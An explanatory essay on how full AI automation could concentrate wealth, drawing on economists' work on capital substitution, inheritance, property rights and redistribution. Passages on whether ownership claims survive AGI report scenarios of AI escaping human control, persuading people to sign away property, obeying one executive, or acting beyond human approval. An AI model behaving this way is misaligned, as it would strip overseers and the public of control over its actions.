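Wages rise in every row. With a hundred times as much capital and an elasticity of 2, workers would get 13% of income but earn 4.6 times as much as at the start. A falling labour share therefore doesn't have to make workers poorer, although it leaves them with much less of whatever people compete for.

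Under full automation, extra capital would provide labour as well as tools. Trammell and Patel expect the share of income going to the owners of robots to rise towards 100%. They don't claim that nobody would work, and in a note added in January 2026 they say that wages might even be very high.

### How easily have machines replaced people so far?

Most estimates of the elasticity are below 1. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) collected 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. Trammell and Patel cite the result as robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour. An earlier version, *The elasticity of factor substitution between capital and labor*, used 738 estimates and put the long-run value at 0.6 to 0.7.

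In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) reviewed 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for selective publication and two problems of method. A tenfold increase in capital would cut capital's share of income from 40% to 34% at an elasticity of 0.9, and to less than 1% at 0.3. At either elasticity, saving alone would not let the rich capture most of the economy's income.

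Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which is further evidence that workers have been scarce. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 1,000 robots that do the same job equally well. Making the robots 1% more efficient would then be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient. The focus on saving labour therefore suggests that machines could not simply take the workers' place.

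The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth tends to become more concentrated, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a shock such as a war interrupts the process. Accumulating capital raises its share of income only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, and Piketty put it at 1.3 to 1.6. According to Trammell and Patel, his only evidence was that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the middle of the twentieth century than before or since, and that the capital share dipped then too. With an elasticity below 1, the share should have risen. They reply that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, and that the pattern reverses if one excludes housing and adjusts for depreciation and prices.

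Piketty seems to have lost this argument, though he no longer presents growing concentration of wealth as the main story. In *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years Later* (2025), he describes a long movement towards equality since the late eighteenth century. He still thinks that returns on capital above the growth rate push towards inequality, and that only strong institutions can overcome them.

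All these estimates come from economies in which machines could not do most jobs. Knoblach and Stoeckl review the research and find that the elasticity depends on many features of technology and institutions, so it can change. There is good evidence that the elasticity has been low, but that evidence doesn't show what it would be once a robot could do anything a worker can.

*AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), by an economist at Haver Analytics, calls a decline in labour's share the "surefire marker" that companies are adopting AI agents. But the American labour share was already falling before AI agents existed, so a decline would be an ambiguous sign of their adoption.

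### Why fortunes would drift apart

Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and live entirely on the returns. One reinvests 90% of its income and the other 70%. If both earn 20% a year, their fortunes grow by 18% and 14% a year. After 60 years, the first family is about eight times as rich as the second.

| Return of the family that reinvests 90% | Return of the family that reinvests 70% | Ratio of their fortunes after 60 years |
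|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 1.8 |
| 20% | 20% | 8 |
| 22% | 20% | 20 |

The same difference in thrift matters much more when returns are high. At a 5% return, which would not be unusual today, the thriftier family is less than twice as rich as the other after 60 years. Trammell and Patel argue that nothing would narrow the gap between the two families if machines replaced labour. Today, when people save more, returns fall and wages rise, and someone with no inheritance can save from a salary.

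The gap in spending would be smaller than the gap in wealth. The careful family spends 2% of its fortune each year and the other spends 6%, so the careful family lives on less for the first 32 years. After 60 years it has eight times the wealth but spends only 2.6 times as much. According to the blogger thezvi in *Dos Capital*, the economist Tom Holden objected along these lines that people should worry about inequality in consumption. That objection is reasonable if wealth is only for buying things, but weaker if wealth also brings political influence, which a family can gain without spending most of its fortune.

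Both families would be very rich. If each began with $100,000, the less careful one would have about $260 million after 60 years. The people left behind would be those who began with nothing, because they would have no wealth on which to earn a 20% return. Trammell and Patel say that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

### Taking the right amount of risk

Owners also have to get through bad years to keep their fortunes. The Kelly rule gives the share of wealth to risk on each bet to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which in the long run makes wealth grow as fast as possible. For a bet that doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it 40% of the time, that share is 20%.

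| Share of wealth risked on each round | Typical wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 times the starting amount |
| 20% | 7.5 times the starting amount |
| 50% | 3% of the starting amount |

Investors who risk half of everything they own do best on average, but only because a few very lucky ones win enormous sums while most are nearly ruined.

Trammell and Patel use a mathematical result which shows that if everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, people who follow something close to the Kelly rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the end. The result describes what happens as time goes to infinity. In the example, the Kelly investor is only about three times as rich as the timid investor after 100 rounds. Trammell and Patel recommend that people who are not already among the richest take unusually large risks. These people would probably go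 bust, but they would have no other hope of catching up.

### Who gets into the best investments

A rich family might also earn more on each dollar it invests than a poorer one. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. He thought this was because the largest endowments could hire better managers and choose from more investments.

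Trammell and Patel worry most about private companies. New firms do much of their growing before they sell shares to the public, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. The share of American corporate capital in private firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% when they wrote. They think it rose largely because more of a company's value now lies in its technology, which outsiders find hard to judge and the company may not want to reveal. If a few people eventually owned almost everything, companies would have even less reason to sell shares to everyone else.

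Ordinary savers can buy Anthropic's shares now that the company has listed them, but they could not do so during its early years of growth.

Founders of new companies often become rich without having inherited much, which has limited the advantage of old money. Trammell and Patel expect people to stop making fortunes this way when the entrepreneurs are AI systems that somebody owns.

Trammell and Patel expect that AI would give people with the same budget the same investment advice, so talent for investing would stop mattering. But a larger fortune can pay for more advice. If the best service cost $1 million a year, it would take 0.1% of a $1 billion fortune and 10% of a $10 million one. Ten thousand people with $100,000 each could pool their money into a $1 billion fund and share the fee, as people already do in investment funds. It would be harder for a pooled fund to invest in the best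 private companies, and Trammell and Ho suggest that a large state fund might do this more efficiently than individuals could.

With equal advice, the two families' wealth would still diverge, but the ratio after 60 years would be eight instead of twenty. The remaining gap comes from differences in saving.

### How unequal could incomes become?

Economists often summarise inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US coefficient at 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. (They first gave 0.83 for wealth, from a UBS report that is no longer online.) If all income came from capital, and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75.

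But people own different mixes of assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, usually a home. An ordinary house is of little use in automated production, and most of its value isn't in the land. Trammell and Patel calculate that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

Company shares are more likely to gain from automation, and few people own most of them. The richest 1% of American households hold 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% hold 39%, and the poorer half hold 1%. Trammell and Patel estimate a Gini coefficient well above 0.9 for these holdings. They suggest, as an illustration, that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95 if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. They put the highest national figure on record at 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. If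 the richest kept saving at higher rates and earning higher returns, inequality would not settle.

### Poor countries would lose their best way to catch up

Poor countries have been catching up because they have many workers whose labour they use badly. When they import existing equipment and methods, output per worker rises quickly. Trammell and Patel credit the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz with pointing out in 2021 that this catch-up would end once capital could easily replace labour.

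Suppose two countries have the same technology, but one has ten times as much capital per person. If machines need workers and the elasticity is 0.5, the richer country produces only about 56% more per person (the earlier example, with the poorer country as the starting point). If machines can work alone, it produces ten times as much. Extra capital then adds as much output in the richer country as in the poorer one, so the tenfold gap remains if both save at the same rate.

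Foreign companies might still build robot factories in a poor country, perhaps for its sunshine or empty land. The country's output could then rise a great deal while most of the profit went abroad, so the statistics would understate how poor its people were.

Natural resources would help some countries. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf partly because of its oil. But Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5% of world income goes to natural resources. Even if the poorest countries owned every mine and oil field, resources might not give them more than that share for a long time. Countries also don't always own the resources within their borders, and foreigners own about half of South Africa's.

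### Would people still pay for people?

The argument is weaker if people still want some things from other people. A concert by human musicians needs human musicians, however good the robots are. Trammell later examined this objection himself. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, describes someone whose satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L is the amount of human services. The machines can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as the people can. But there are only so many people, while machines can multiply. With L fixed at 1, spending divides as follows.

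| Machine-made goods (K) | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Once people have as many machine-made goods as they can enjoy, they spend nearly all their extra money on things humans provide, such as concerts. The owners of the machines would then earn little from them, because machine-made goods would be too plentiful to sell for much.

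Trammell doubts that this will happen, mainly because inventors keep coming up with new things for people to want. The original version of Coca-Cola fell from more than half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth now. Its maker could limit the supply to keep it valuable, but rivals invented hundreds of alternatives. Similarly, an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers, but people now spend it on cars and phones.

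He also points out that human services take time to enjoy. If machine-made entertainment became good enough, people might skip an average concert even if it were free. And the very rich may care most about being richer than one another, in which case they would keep buying capital.

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas is more optimistic about human work. He argues that as people get richer, they want more of the things whose value depends on who provides them. In one of his experiments, people bid 44% more for a human-made art print if it was the only copy, but only 21% more for an AI-made one. Imas also cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who found that rising incomes explain over three quarters of the historical shift between farming, manufacturing and services. He predicts that labour's share of income will stay substantial, but not that it will rise.

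Trammell replied in the comments under Imas's essay that the rich have spent a larger share of their money on human services than the poor since the Dark Ages, yet people are vastly richer now and almost none of their spending goes to human performers. This is a strong point about performers, but Imas also includes teachers, nurses and carers, and says that such work employs nearly 50 million Americans. That figure doesn't show that people prefer humans to machines, because no machine can yet do most of these jobs well. Nobody knows how many patients would pay extra for a human nurse if a robot were better at nursing.

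The share of income that goes to workers matters a great deal for people without capital. If workers kept 30% of all income and shared it equally, nobody would have less than 30% of the average income, however long the richest families went on saving. If workers kept 5%, which Trammell considers possible, that minimum would fall to 5% of the average. It would be lower still if most of the workers' share went to a few famous entertainers.

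### What if returns fall?

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) is the most detailed reply to Trammell and Patel. Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, but he thinks that share would approach 100% only in extreme cases, where nobody has any remaining advantage over machines in anything or capital keeps growing without limit.

Capital can grow without limit only if the return on one more machine always covers depreciation plus what savers demand for waiting, which Albrecht suggests is 3% to 5% a year. Rapid progress speeds up depreciation because next year's chips make this year's less valuable. Albrecht thinks AI hardware could lose 30% of its value a year, which would put the required return at about 33%.

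To judge his argument, suppose the capital share is 40% and the capital stock is four times yearly output, so capital earns 10% a year before depreciation. If AI then raises the elasticity to 2, the return on capital falls towards 4% as capital accumulates, but never below it. If AI also makes each dollar's worth of machines more productive, that minimum rises in proportion.

| Productivity of machines per dollar | Required return | Lowest return, however much capital there is | Where the capital share ends up |
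|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 8% | 4% | 50% |
| 5 times | 8% | 20% | near 100% |
| 5 times | 33% | 20% | 61% |
| 10 times | 33% | 40% | near 100% |

Albrecht is right that easy substitution alone is not enough to push the capital share to 100%, and that faster depreciation could stop it well short of that. But this obstacle looks small compared with the returns implied by some forecasts for full automation. Davidson and Hadshar expect a robot factory to copy itself once a year, which is a return of roughly 100% a year, far above the required 33%.

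Income could still be very unequal if capital's share of it stayed below 100%. If that share reached 61%, and wealth and wages were about as unequal as American wealth and incomes are now, the Gini coefficient for income could reach about 0.62, close to the South African record.

Land or energy might be a more lasting limit on returns, which would fall if factories and solar panels eventually covered every useful site. Trammell and Patel accept that natural resources' share of income would probably rise to 100% near the limits of technology, but they think this is a long way off. Lower returns would make fortunes diverge more slowly. At a return of 2%, the family that reinvests 90% of its income would be only 1.3 times as rich as the other after 60 years. Slower divergence would not help people who owned no land, and the families that had gained most from robots would have had plenty of time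 to buy it.

### Children, and heirs who spend

The more heirs share a fortune, the less each one gets. Suppose the family that reinvests 90% has three children in every generation, while the family that reinvests 70% has one. After two generations, the first family's fortune is about eight times as large as the second's, but nine grandchildren share it. Ignoring any wealth gained by marriage, each would be slightly poorer than the second family's only grandchild.

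An heir could also erase the careful family's entire 60-year advantage by spending seven eighths of its money. Some rich families have always lost their fortunes this way, but their children could at least earn a living and save. Trammell and Patel think that under full automation such a family would essentially never recover.

Rich parents who understood this would try to stop their children from spending. They can already leave money in a trust that pays out slowly, and an AI trustee might be harder to persuade than a human one. Charitable foundations could grow almost as fast as the thriftiest families. American foundations must generally pay out at least 5% of their assets each year, but one that earned 20% and paid out 5% would grow about 15% a year. If courts continued to recognise its property, it would be more than 4,000 times as large after 60 years.

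## Would today's ownership claims last until the grandchildren?

A fortune that compounds for 60 years will be worth nothing to a family if those in power no longer recognize the family's claim to it. The planets picture assumes that a share bought now will still count after the largest economic change in history. thezvi thinks this assumption is unwise, and quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called it a "huge, bizarre, and unflagged presumption". He finds the assumption especially odd in an essay by Trammell and Patel that calls for heavy taxes on wealth, because such taxes are themselves a polite way for a state to override private property.

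### Who would honour the shares?

Lermen (2026), in *On Owning Galaxies*, argues that property is an entry in a government database and lasts only while somebody with enough force defends it. A superhuman AI would give that force to whoever controlled it. He imagines a chief executive who has made such an AI obey him personally. If the board cited its legal right to dismiss him, he could refuse to leave. If the AI obeyed nobody, the board's documents would matter even less.

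Shareholders could also lose their property without anybody breaking the law. An AI much smarter than people could persuade them to sign it away. Several AIs might respect one another's property because fighting wastes resources, but not extend this to people. And an AI that cared about everybody's welfare would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth it found. Shareholders therefore need an AI that neither takes the galaxies for itself nor shares them out among everybody.

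Lermen compares rich people who lack military power to the Aztecs, whose gold the Spanish took. The comparison mostly works, though conquerors sometimes honor old claims when doing so is useful to them. Spain gave one of Moctezuma's daughters a town and its tribute, and Mexico was still paying pensions to some of his descendants in the early 1930s, but very few other Aztec families did so well.

Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, thinks owners would lose even if every AI did exactly what it was told. Once machines do all the work, he argues, nobody needs the shareholders, because they don't run the factories, fight in the army or staff the government. In a serious war the government would want their factories, and they would have no army to stop it from taking them. He imagines generals and members of Congress replacing all the directors of the arms company Raytheon overnight,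 and the AI that runs the company continuing to build missiles.

The usual objection is that governments pay for seizing property, because people work and invest less when they expect to lose the proceeds. Borretti replies that an obedient AI works just as hard after its owner changes. That removes one of the main practical reasons for a state to respect property, but not the only one. Somebody still has to decide to build instead of consuming, and owners who saw one government seize factories could put their next ones in another country. (This threat would mean little to a government that already controlled most of the world's industry.)

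He doesn't expect the officials to keep what they take either. People are slow and need sleep, so a state at war would gain by letting AI act without waiting for them. Eventually the humans nominally in charge would approve whatever the AIs proposed. This requires a stronger assumption than a government taking the shareholders' property does, because it would happen only if rival states failed to agree on keeping people in control.

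### Why the people in charge might keep the old rules

Scott Alexander, replying in the comments under Lermen's essay, accepts that nobody gets anything if AI escapes human control. But he thinks a controllable AI would probably resemble today's models, which companies train to follow a written specification. He expects the specification to require the AI to serve its users, obey national law and defer to some kind of corporate board, with the government gaining a say once it sees what is at stake. The executives and policymakers who could change these rules are rich people who benefit from the current order. They would also have very little time during the transition to design a different order.

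Changing the rules secretly would be difficult too. A chief executive who wanted the AI's personal loyalty would have to replace the staff who train it with people willing to betray everyone else and skilled enough not to cause a catastrophe, then keep the secret for months. Alexander doubts that OpenAI's Sam Altman could do this, because several of the company's earlier alignment teams criticised him, left and founded competitors. One reader replied that a company acting together against the rest of the world might find it much easier.

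Lermen doubts that a specification written for chatbots would control something far more capable. He also notes that OpenAI's specification forbids its models to act as law enforcers, which is a problem for anyone who hopes they will defend property. A model could still obey property law without enforcing it, as most people do, but the owner of a distant galaxy would need someone to enforce the claim.

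Alexander gives good reasons to think that money might survive, but shareholders' wealth might still not be secure. In one ending of *AI 2027*, which he helped to write, a small committee of executives and officials controls the AIs. Lucky investors become trillionaires but still rank below the committee. They stay rich because the committee allows it, so what their grandchildren owned would depend on the committee's successors.

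Spreading the shares widely would give more people a reason to defend them. Bostrom outlines an American AGI company whose shares would go to private investors and sovereign wealth funds around the world. But the foreign investors would probably be the easiest to expropriate, because they couldn't vote in American elections.

Even a small yearly risk of losing everything adds up over two generations. A claim with a 1% chance of being cancelled each year has about a 55% chance of lasting 60 years. At 5% a year, it has about a 5% chance. Nobody knows the right figure for a world with AGI. Investors in Russian companies lost everything after 1917, and investors in Chinese companies lost nearly everything after 1949, while most American shareholders kept their legal rights throughout. Someone could sensibly gamble on AI shares because the reward might be enormous, yet think it unlikely that anyone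 will honour them in the 2080s.

### What became of rich families before

In 1427 the Republic of Florence surveyed the property and occupations of about 10,000 households. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, matched the surnames in that survey with those in the city's 2011 tax records. About 800 surnames appeared in both, and about 52,000 modern taxpayers had one of them. Nobody has complete family trees for six centuries, so the comparison uses the average earnings and property of people who share a surname.

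If people with a given surname earned 10% more in 1427, people with that surname earn about 0.4% more today. Descendants of a family at the 90th percentile in 1427 earn about 5% more than descendants of one at the 10th, and the same comparison for property gives a 12% difference. When Barone and Mocetti shuffled the modern surnames at random a million times, fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced a link as strong as the real one, so the link probably isn't a coincidence.

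Any trace after about 20 generations is surprising. In modern Florence, children keep roughly 46% of their fathers' advantage in earnings. If every generation had kept only that much, less than a millionth of the original advantage would be left by now. Barone and Mocetti suggest that a trace survives partly because families moved up and down much less before industrialisation.

But the remaining advantage is tiny compared with the original fortunes. The published elasticity implies that the richer family had tens of times as much property as the poorer one in 1427. Today's 12% difference is worth about €19,000 on an average holding. Even this may be too high, because about a third of the 1427 households have no matching surname in the modern records. Under the extreme assumption that all those families lost their entire advantage, the link in earnings would be less than half as strong.

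Surnames also don't reveal how much of the 12% is inherited property and how much later generations earned. People whose ancestors' surnames were common among lawyers, bankers or goldsmiths are slightly more likely to work in the same occupation, so families may also have passed down some training or contacts.

China's revolution is a better test of what survives when a family loses its assets. In *Persistence Through Revolutions* (2020), the economist Alberto Alesina and four co-authors studied families that had belonged to the elite before the Communists took power. Land reform took the landlords' property around 1950, and the Cultural Revolution later attacked the elite's advantages in education. The children of the old elite were no better off than others, but the grandchildren now earn about 16% more than people from other families and have about 11% more schooling. Alesina and his co-authors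 found evidence that parents had passed on knowledge and values, and that networks of relatives had survived.

In the American South, the lost property consisted of human beings. Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, compared white households that had been equally rich in 1860 but had held different amounts of their wealth in slaves. According to Bunk's *White Americans' Hold on Wealth Is Old, Deep, and Nearly Unshakeable*, the largest slaveholding families lost 38% of their wealth at the median and 75% at the top. Their sons had almost entirely recovered by 1900, and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940. (In an earlier version of the study, the grandsons went on to do better than their counterparts in education and occupation.)

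"Caught up" here means caught up with other families that had been equally rich before the war. Most former slaveholders had kept their land, unlike the Chinese landlords. Ager and colleagues think marriages and connections with other elite families may have helped the recovery, while inherited skill and enterprise seem to have mattered less.

The largest fortunes can lose their rank without a revolution. *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (2015), by Robert Arnott, William Bernstein and Lillian Wu, compared the Forbes lists of the 400 richest Americans for 1982 and 2014. Only 34 names from the first list were on the second. Some of the missing people had died, and their heirs had divided the money. The minimum fortune needed to make the list also rose from about $75 million to about $1.5 billion, or nearly 10% a year, so a family could have become 15 times as rich and still dropped off. American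 shares returned more than 10% a year over the same period with dividends reinvested, so a family could have kept its place by owning an index fund, but only if it spent and gave away very little.

### When skill no longer rebuilds a fortune

The Chinese grandchildren recovered partly because employers pay educated workers more. Under full automation, employers would have no reason to. Trammell and Patel expect a child's wealth to depend on how much the parents have per child and what fraction they pass on, and no longer on the knowledge and upbringing they provide. Knowledge and upbringing were the old elite's most durable inheritance, but they would then earn almost no income. Children's wealth would depend almost entirely on inherited shares and land, which families have often lost.

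If the state confiscated a family's assets, the family would have much less chance of recovering than the Chinese or Southern families had. Its members might still marry into money, as some former slaveholders' sons did, if people who had kept their money were willing to marry them.

Young people would be in a similar position. Without wages to save from, they would have to wait for an inheritance, and might wait a very long time if people lived much longer.

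### Long lives, trusts and AI trustees

When someone dies, taxes and division among heirs break up their fortune. This table shows what share of a parent's fortune each heir would get under some simple assumptions, and how long that share would take to grow to the size of the original fortune. The growth rates are for a family that reinvests 90% of its income and earns 5% or 20% a year.

| What happens at death | Each heir's share | Years to grow back at 4.5% | Years to grow back at 18% |
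|---|---|---|---|
| 40% tax, one heir | 60% | 12 | 3 |
| No tax, three heirs | 33% | 25 | 7 |
| 40% tax, three heirs | 20% | 37 | 10 |

High returns would let heirs quickly make up the wealth lost to estate tax and division. But they would never catch up with a rival who hadn't died and whose money grew at the same rate. If the estate were taxed at 40% and split among three heirs at each of two deaths, each grandchild would have 4% as much as that rival.

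If owners stopped dying, their grandchildren might own no planets, because the grandparents would still own them. Someone who kept a fortune growing at 18% a year from age 60 to 90 would end up about 140 times as rich. Trammell and Patel think parents might respond by giving money away much earlier. Those gifts would have to be deliberate, whereas about half of what people leave today is money they would have needed if they had lived as long as they planned for.

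A trust can hold a fortune together even if its owners die. English common law traditionally let people tie up property for roughly the lifetime of somebody already living plus 21 years. South Dakota abolished its limit in 1983, and several other American states now allow trusts to last for centuries or forever. These trusts are too new for anyone to know whether they will last that long. Older endowments are not encouraging, since English monasteries had held land for centuries when Henry VIII took nearly all of it between 1536 and 1541.

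An AI trustee might resist a grandson who tried to persuade it to release the money early. Its protection against a government would depend on who could change its instructions. If a court or legislature could change them, the trust would be only as safe as the law made it. If nobody could, a private fortune would be growing outside the state's control, and few governments that knew about it would allow that.

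thezvi finds it funny that Trammell and Patel consider charitable trusts as a growing source of capital but not the AIs themselves. The two might be hard to tell apart. An AI that managed a fortune forever on a dead person's instructions would choose what to buy, whom to pay and when to sell. The grandchildren would get whatever those instructions allowed, and might have no more power to change them than anybody else.

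## Would everyone else live on a permanent dole?

People who call the future a permanent dole may mean that most people would be poor, that they would rank far below the owners, or that they would depend on someone else's decision to keep paying them. These problems can occur separately. A billionaire's child, for example, has plenty of money but depends entirely on a parent.

### How much would it cost to keep everyone comfortable?

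World output is about $14,000 a year per person at market exchange rates. If it rose a hundredfold and governments shared out 1% of it equally, everyone would get about $14,000 a year. Most people have less than that now, though it is only about a sixth of the American average. If output rose less, the same payment would take a larger share of it.

| What happens | Share of output needed to give everyone today's average living standard |
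|---|---|
| Output rises 100 times | 1% |
| Output rises 100 times and the population doubles | 2% |
| Output rises 100 times, and so does the price of land, which takes a tenth of spending | about 11% |
| Output rises only 10 times | 10% |

Land would become that expensive if people kept spending the same fraction of their income on it, because nobody can make much more of it. Someone who spends a tenth of their income on land today would then need ten times their income to keep the same plot.

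Scott Alexander's joke on Astral Codex Ten about owning a moon relies on similar arithmetic. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth, which would be an enormous amount if he owned galaxies. Alexander made the case more seriously in *Open Thread 415* in January 2026. After hundredfold growth, he writes, $25,000 in the stock market would become $2.5 million, and people without savings would need to receive only about 1% of wealth through charity or government. The American government already redistributes about 25% of income, and charities another 2%.

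His argument about savings depends on an ordinary portfolio growing as fast as the economy, but privately held companies might capture much of the growth. It also doesn't apply to the 42% of Americans who, according to Trammell and Patel, owned no shares in 2022. His argument about redistribution is much stronger, because even the 11% in the table is less than half of what the American government redistributes now.

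Growth might come too late for many people, though. At 10% a year, output takes 48 years to rise a hundredfold. After ten years, giving everyone today's average income would still take 39% of output, compared with about 7% if growth were 30% a year. Alexander accepts that people in the first industries to automate could have a very bad time, that there might be many of them, and that this period could outlast their savings. He objects to calling them a permanent underclass because their suffering would end. But if growth were only 10%, their suffering could last for much of a working life.

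### Rich, but a hundred times poorer than average

If a few owners kept 99% of output and everyone else shared the remaining 1%, everyone else would have about a hundredth of the average income. Today, that would be about $140 a year, or 40 cents a day. Future recipients would have food, medicine and entertainment that nobody can buy now, but owners could outbid them for anything, including a house near friends or a politician's attention.

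Alexander accepts that people might resent a neighbour who is permanently richer, but he replies that wealth is only one kind of status, and that people also admire Malala Yousafzai and Dolly Parton. This is a sensible answer to envy, but not to unequal political influence, because an admired singer still couldn't outspend an owner who wanted to change the law. Alexander considers rule by a few very rich people a serious danger, but he treats it as a question about democracy and freedom, separate from whether his readers would be poor. The two questions are hard to keep apart, because people would get their 1% only as long as those in power agreed to pay it.

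Rudolf Laine worries more that nobody could ever move up in society. With good enough AI, a venture fund could start hundreds of companies without human founders. He thinks AI might affect careers in politics the least, since most people probably want human politicians.

### Why governments might stop caring

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies have treated people well partly because they needed them. A government that lives on taxes from workers gains by building schools and roads and running fair courts. Technology companies provide meals and laundry for their engineers because a rival might otherwise hire them away. Workers can also strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

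If machines did all of this work, those reasons would disappear. A government would no longer earn anything back by paying for schools, even if parents still preferred human teachers. Competition could make this worse, because a country that spent heavily on its people might fall behind one that spent the money on AI.

Drago and Laine take their title from the "resource curse", in which countries with a lot of oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Rulers who get their money from oil or minerals have little financial reason to educate their people. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. OECD countries, mostly rich democracies, got an average of 11.5% of theirs from company taxes in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine expect governments to rely increasingly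 on taxes from AI companies, and see that as a sign that the curse is taking hold.

But on their own figures, the Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, almost the same share as Norway gets from oil. Nearly three quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day, so the source of a government's money is not enough to predict how it treats people.

### What happened in countries that struck oil

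Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, finds that resource-rich countries grew more slowly than others on average over four decades, but he is more interested in the differences among them. He contrasts failures such as Nigeria and Venezuela with successes such as Norway and Botswana. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?*, attribute most of the difference to institutions. Resources raise income where institutions reward production, but lower it where institutions reward grabbing wealth. Resources can also make bad institutions worse.

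Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. Its government put much of the oil money into a fund that now holds about $2.2 trillion, or roughly $390,000 for each Norwegian. In Equatorial Guinea, President Obiang's small circle took most of the oil money while most people remained extremely poor. In 2010, 109 of every 1,000 children there still died in early childhood.

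The comparison gives some hope to countries that are well governed when AI replaces labour. But Norway still depends on its citizens, who pay most of its taxes, staff its ministries and serve in its army. Its success shows that a good government can handle a windfall, but staying good is much harder for a government that needs almost none of its citizens.

Oman never had Norway's institutions, yet it shared its oil money too. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare it with Equatorial Guinea because the two had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. (The comparison flatters Oman a little, because it began exporting oil in 1967 and Equatorial Guinea's boom started only in the 1990s.)

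Eibl and Hertog think Oman's rulers became generous because they were frightened. A Marxist-led rebellion threatened to overthrow them in the 1960s and 1970s, and schools and clinics were a way to win people over. Oil money let the rulers pay for both soldiers and clinics. Eibl and Hertog then tested the idea on other countries. In oil states that faced an organised movement to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than in other oil states over the next 15 years. Their results for primary schools were mixed, and they found no similar benefit from separatist movements.

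A ruler with AI might have less to fear from rebellion. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance to detect nearly every serious threat early, and cheap autonomous drones to defeat an armed uprising. They also doubt that concessions won by threats would last once the threat is gone. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to be hard to reverse, because cuts give opponents something to unite around. But this protects people only while their opposition can still hurt the government, so Oman's route to a generous state may no longer be available when people most need it.

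Small payments may not keep the peace either. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that handing out a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but a small share can cause it.

### Could democracy survive without workers?

Trammell and Patel think it could, and that redistribution would get easier while it lasted. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn to encourage them to work hard and start businesses, but that incentive would be unnecessary if machines did both. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages, so they might accept much higher taxes on it.

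Trammell and Patel compare political power with physical fitness. People once got fit through work, and when work stopped requiring physical effort, they had to go to the gym instead. Citizens whose jobs no longer gave them power might similarly have to create it on purpose. Trammell and Patel also suggest that power can come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being needed to make them, and that AI might spread destructive abilities widely, for example by making biological weapons easier to build.

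One reader replied that such weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a government that runs on machines. If the threat worked, the government would have a good reason to keep its population small and closely watched. The reader is right about this example. Threatening to use weapons that would mostly kill other citizens is a terrible way to defend those citizens' rights, and the general idea needs a less dangerous form of power to be convincing.

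Trammell and Ho offer better evidence by pointing out that nearly every developed country already pays large sums to people whose labour has little economic value, including the disabled and especially the elderly. Governments therefore don't support people only for what they produce. But retired people have working children and grandchildren, and workers expect to grow old themselves, so most voters have a personal interest in keeping pensions. Owners who never expected to need a dole would have no such interest. The recipients could outvote them in a democracy, so it is very important that elections continue to decide who governs.

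### Which payments could people defend?

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money, which cut the payment from roughly $2,000 to $1,000 per person. The state's supreme court later upheld the veto, so residents couldn't force the state to pay the full amount, although they could still vote the governor out.

Trammell and Ho compare the main proposals for sharing wealth after AGI by how much control they give people over the capital that produces it. The last column of the table below adds what people could do if a government tried to cut them off.

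| Scheme | What people control | How they could resist cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Cash income | How they spend the money | Vote or protest |
| Free services | Very little, since the government also chooses what to provide | Vote or protest |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Nothing directly; the state owns the shares | Vote for a government that will manage the fund differently |
| Personal capital | Shares of their own | Go to court, vote as shareholders, or move the money |
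| Personal capital with a "kill switch" | Particular machines | Turn the machines off |

Cash lets people choose what to buy, but leaves them to bear the cost if land becomes expensive. A government that promised everyone a home would have to cover that cost itself. A sovereign fund has an advantage over taxes because it can collect dividends from a company wherever the company moves. But the fund would also give whoever ran the government control over the companies, which is dangerous if elections are weak.

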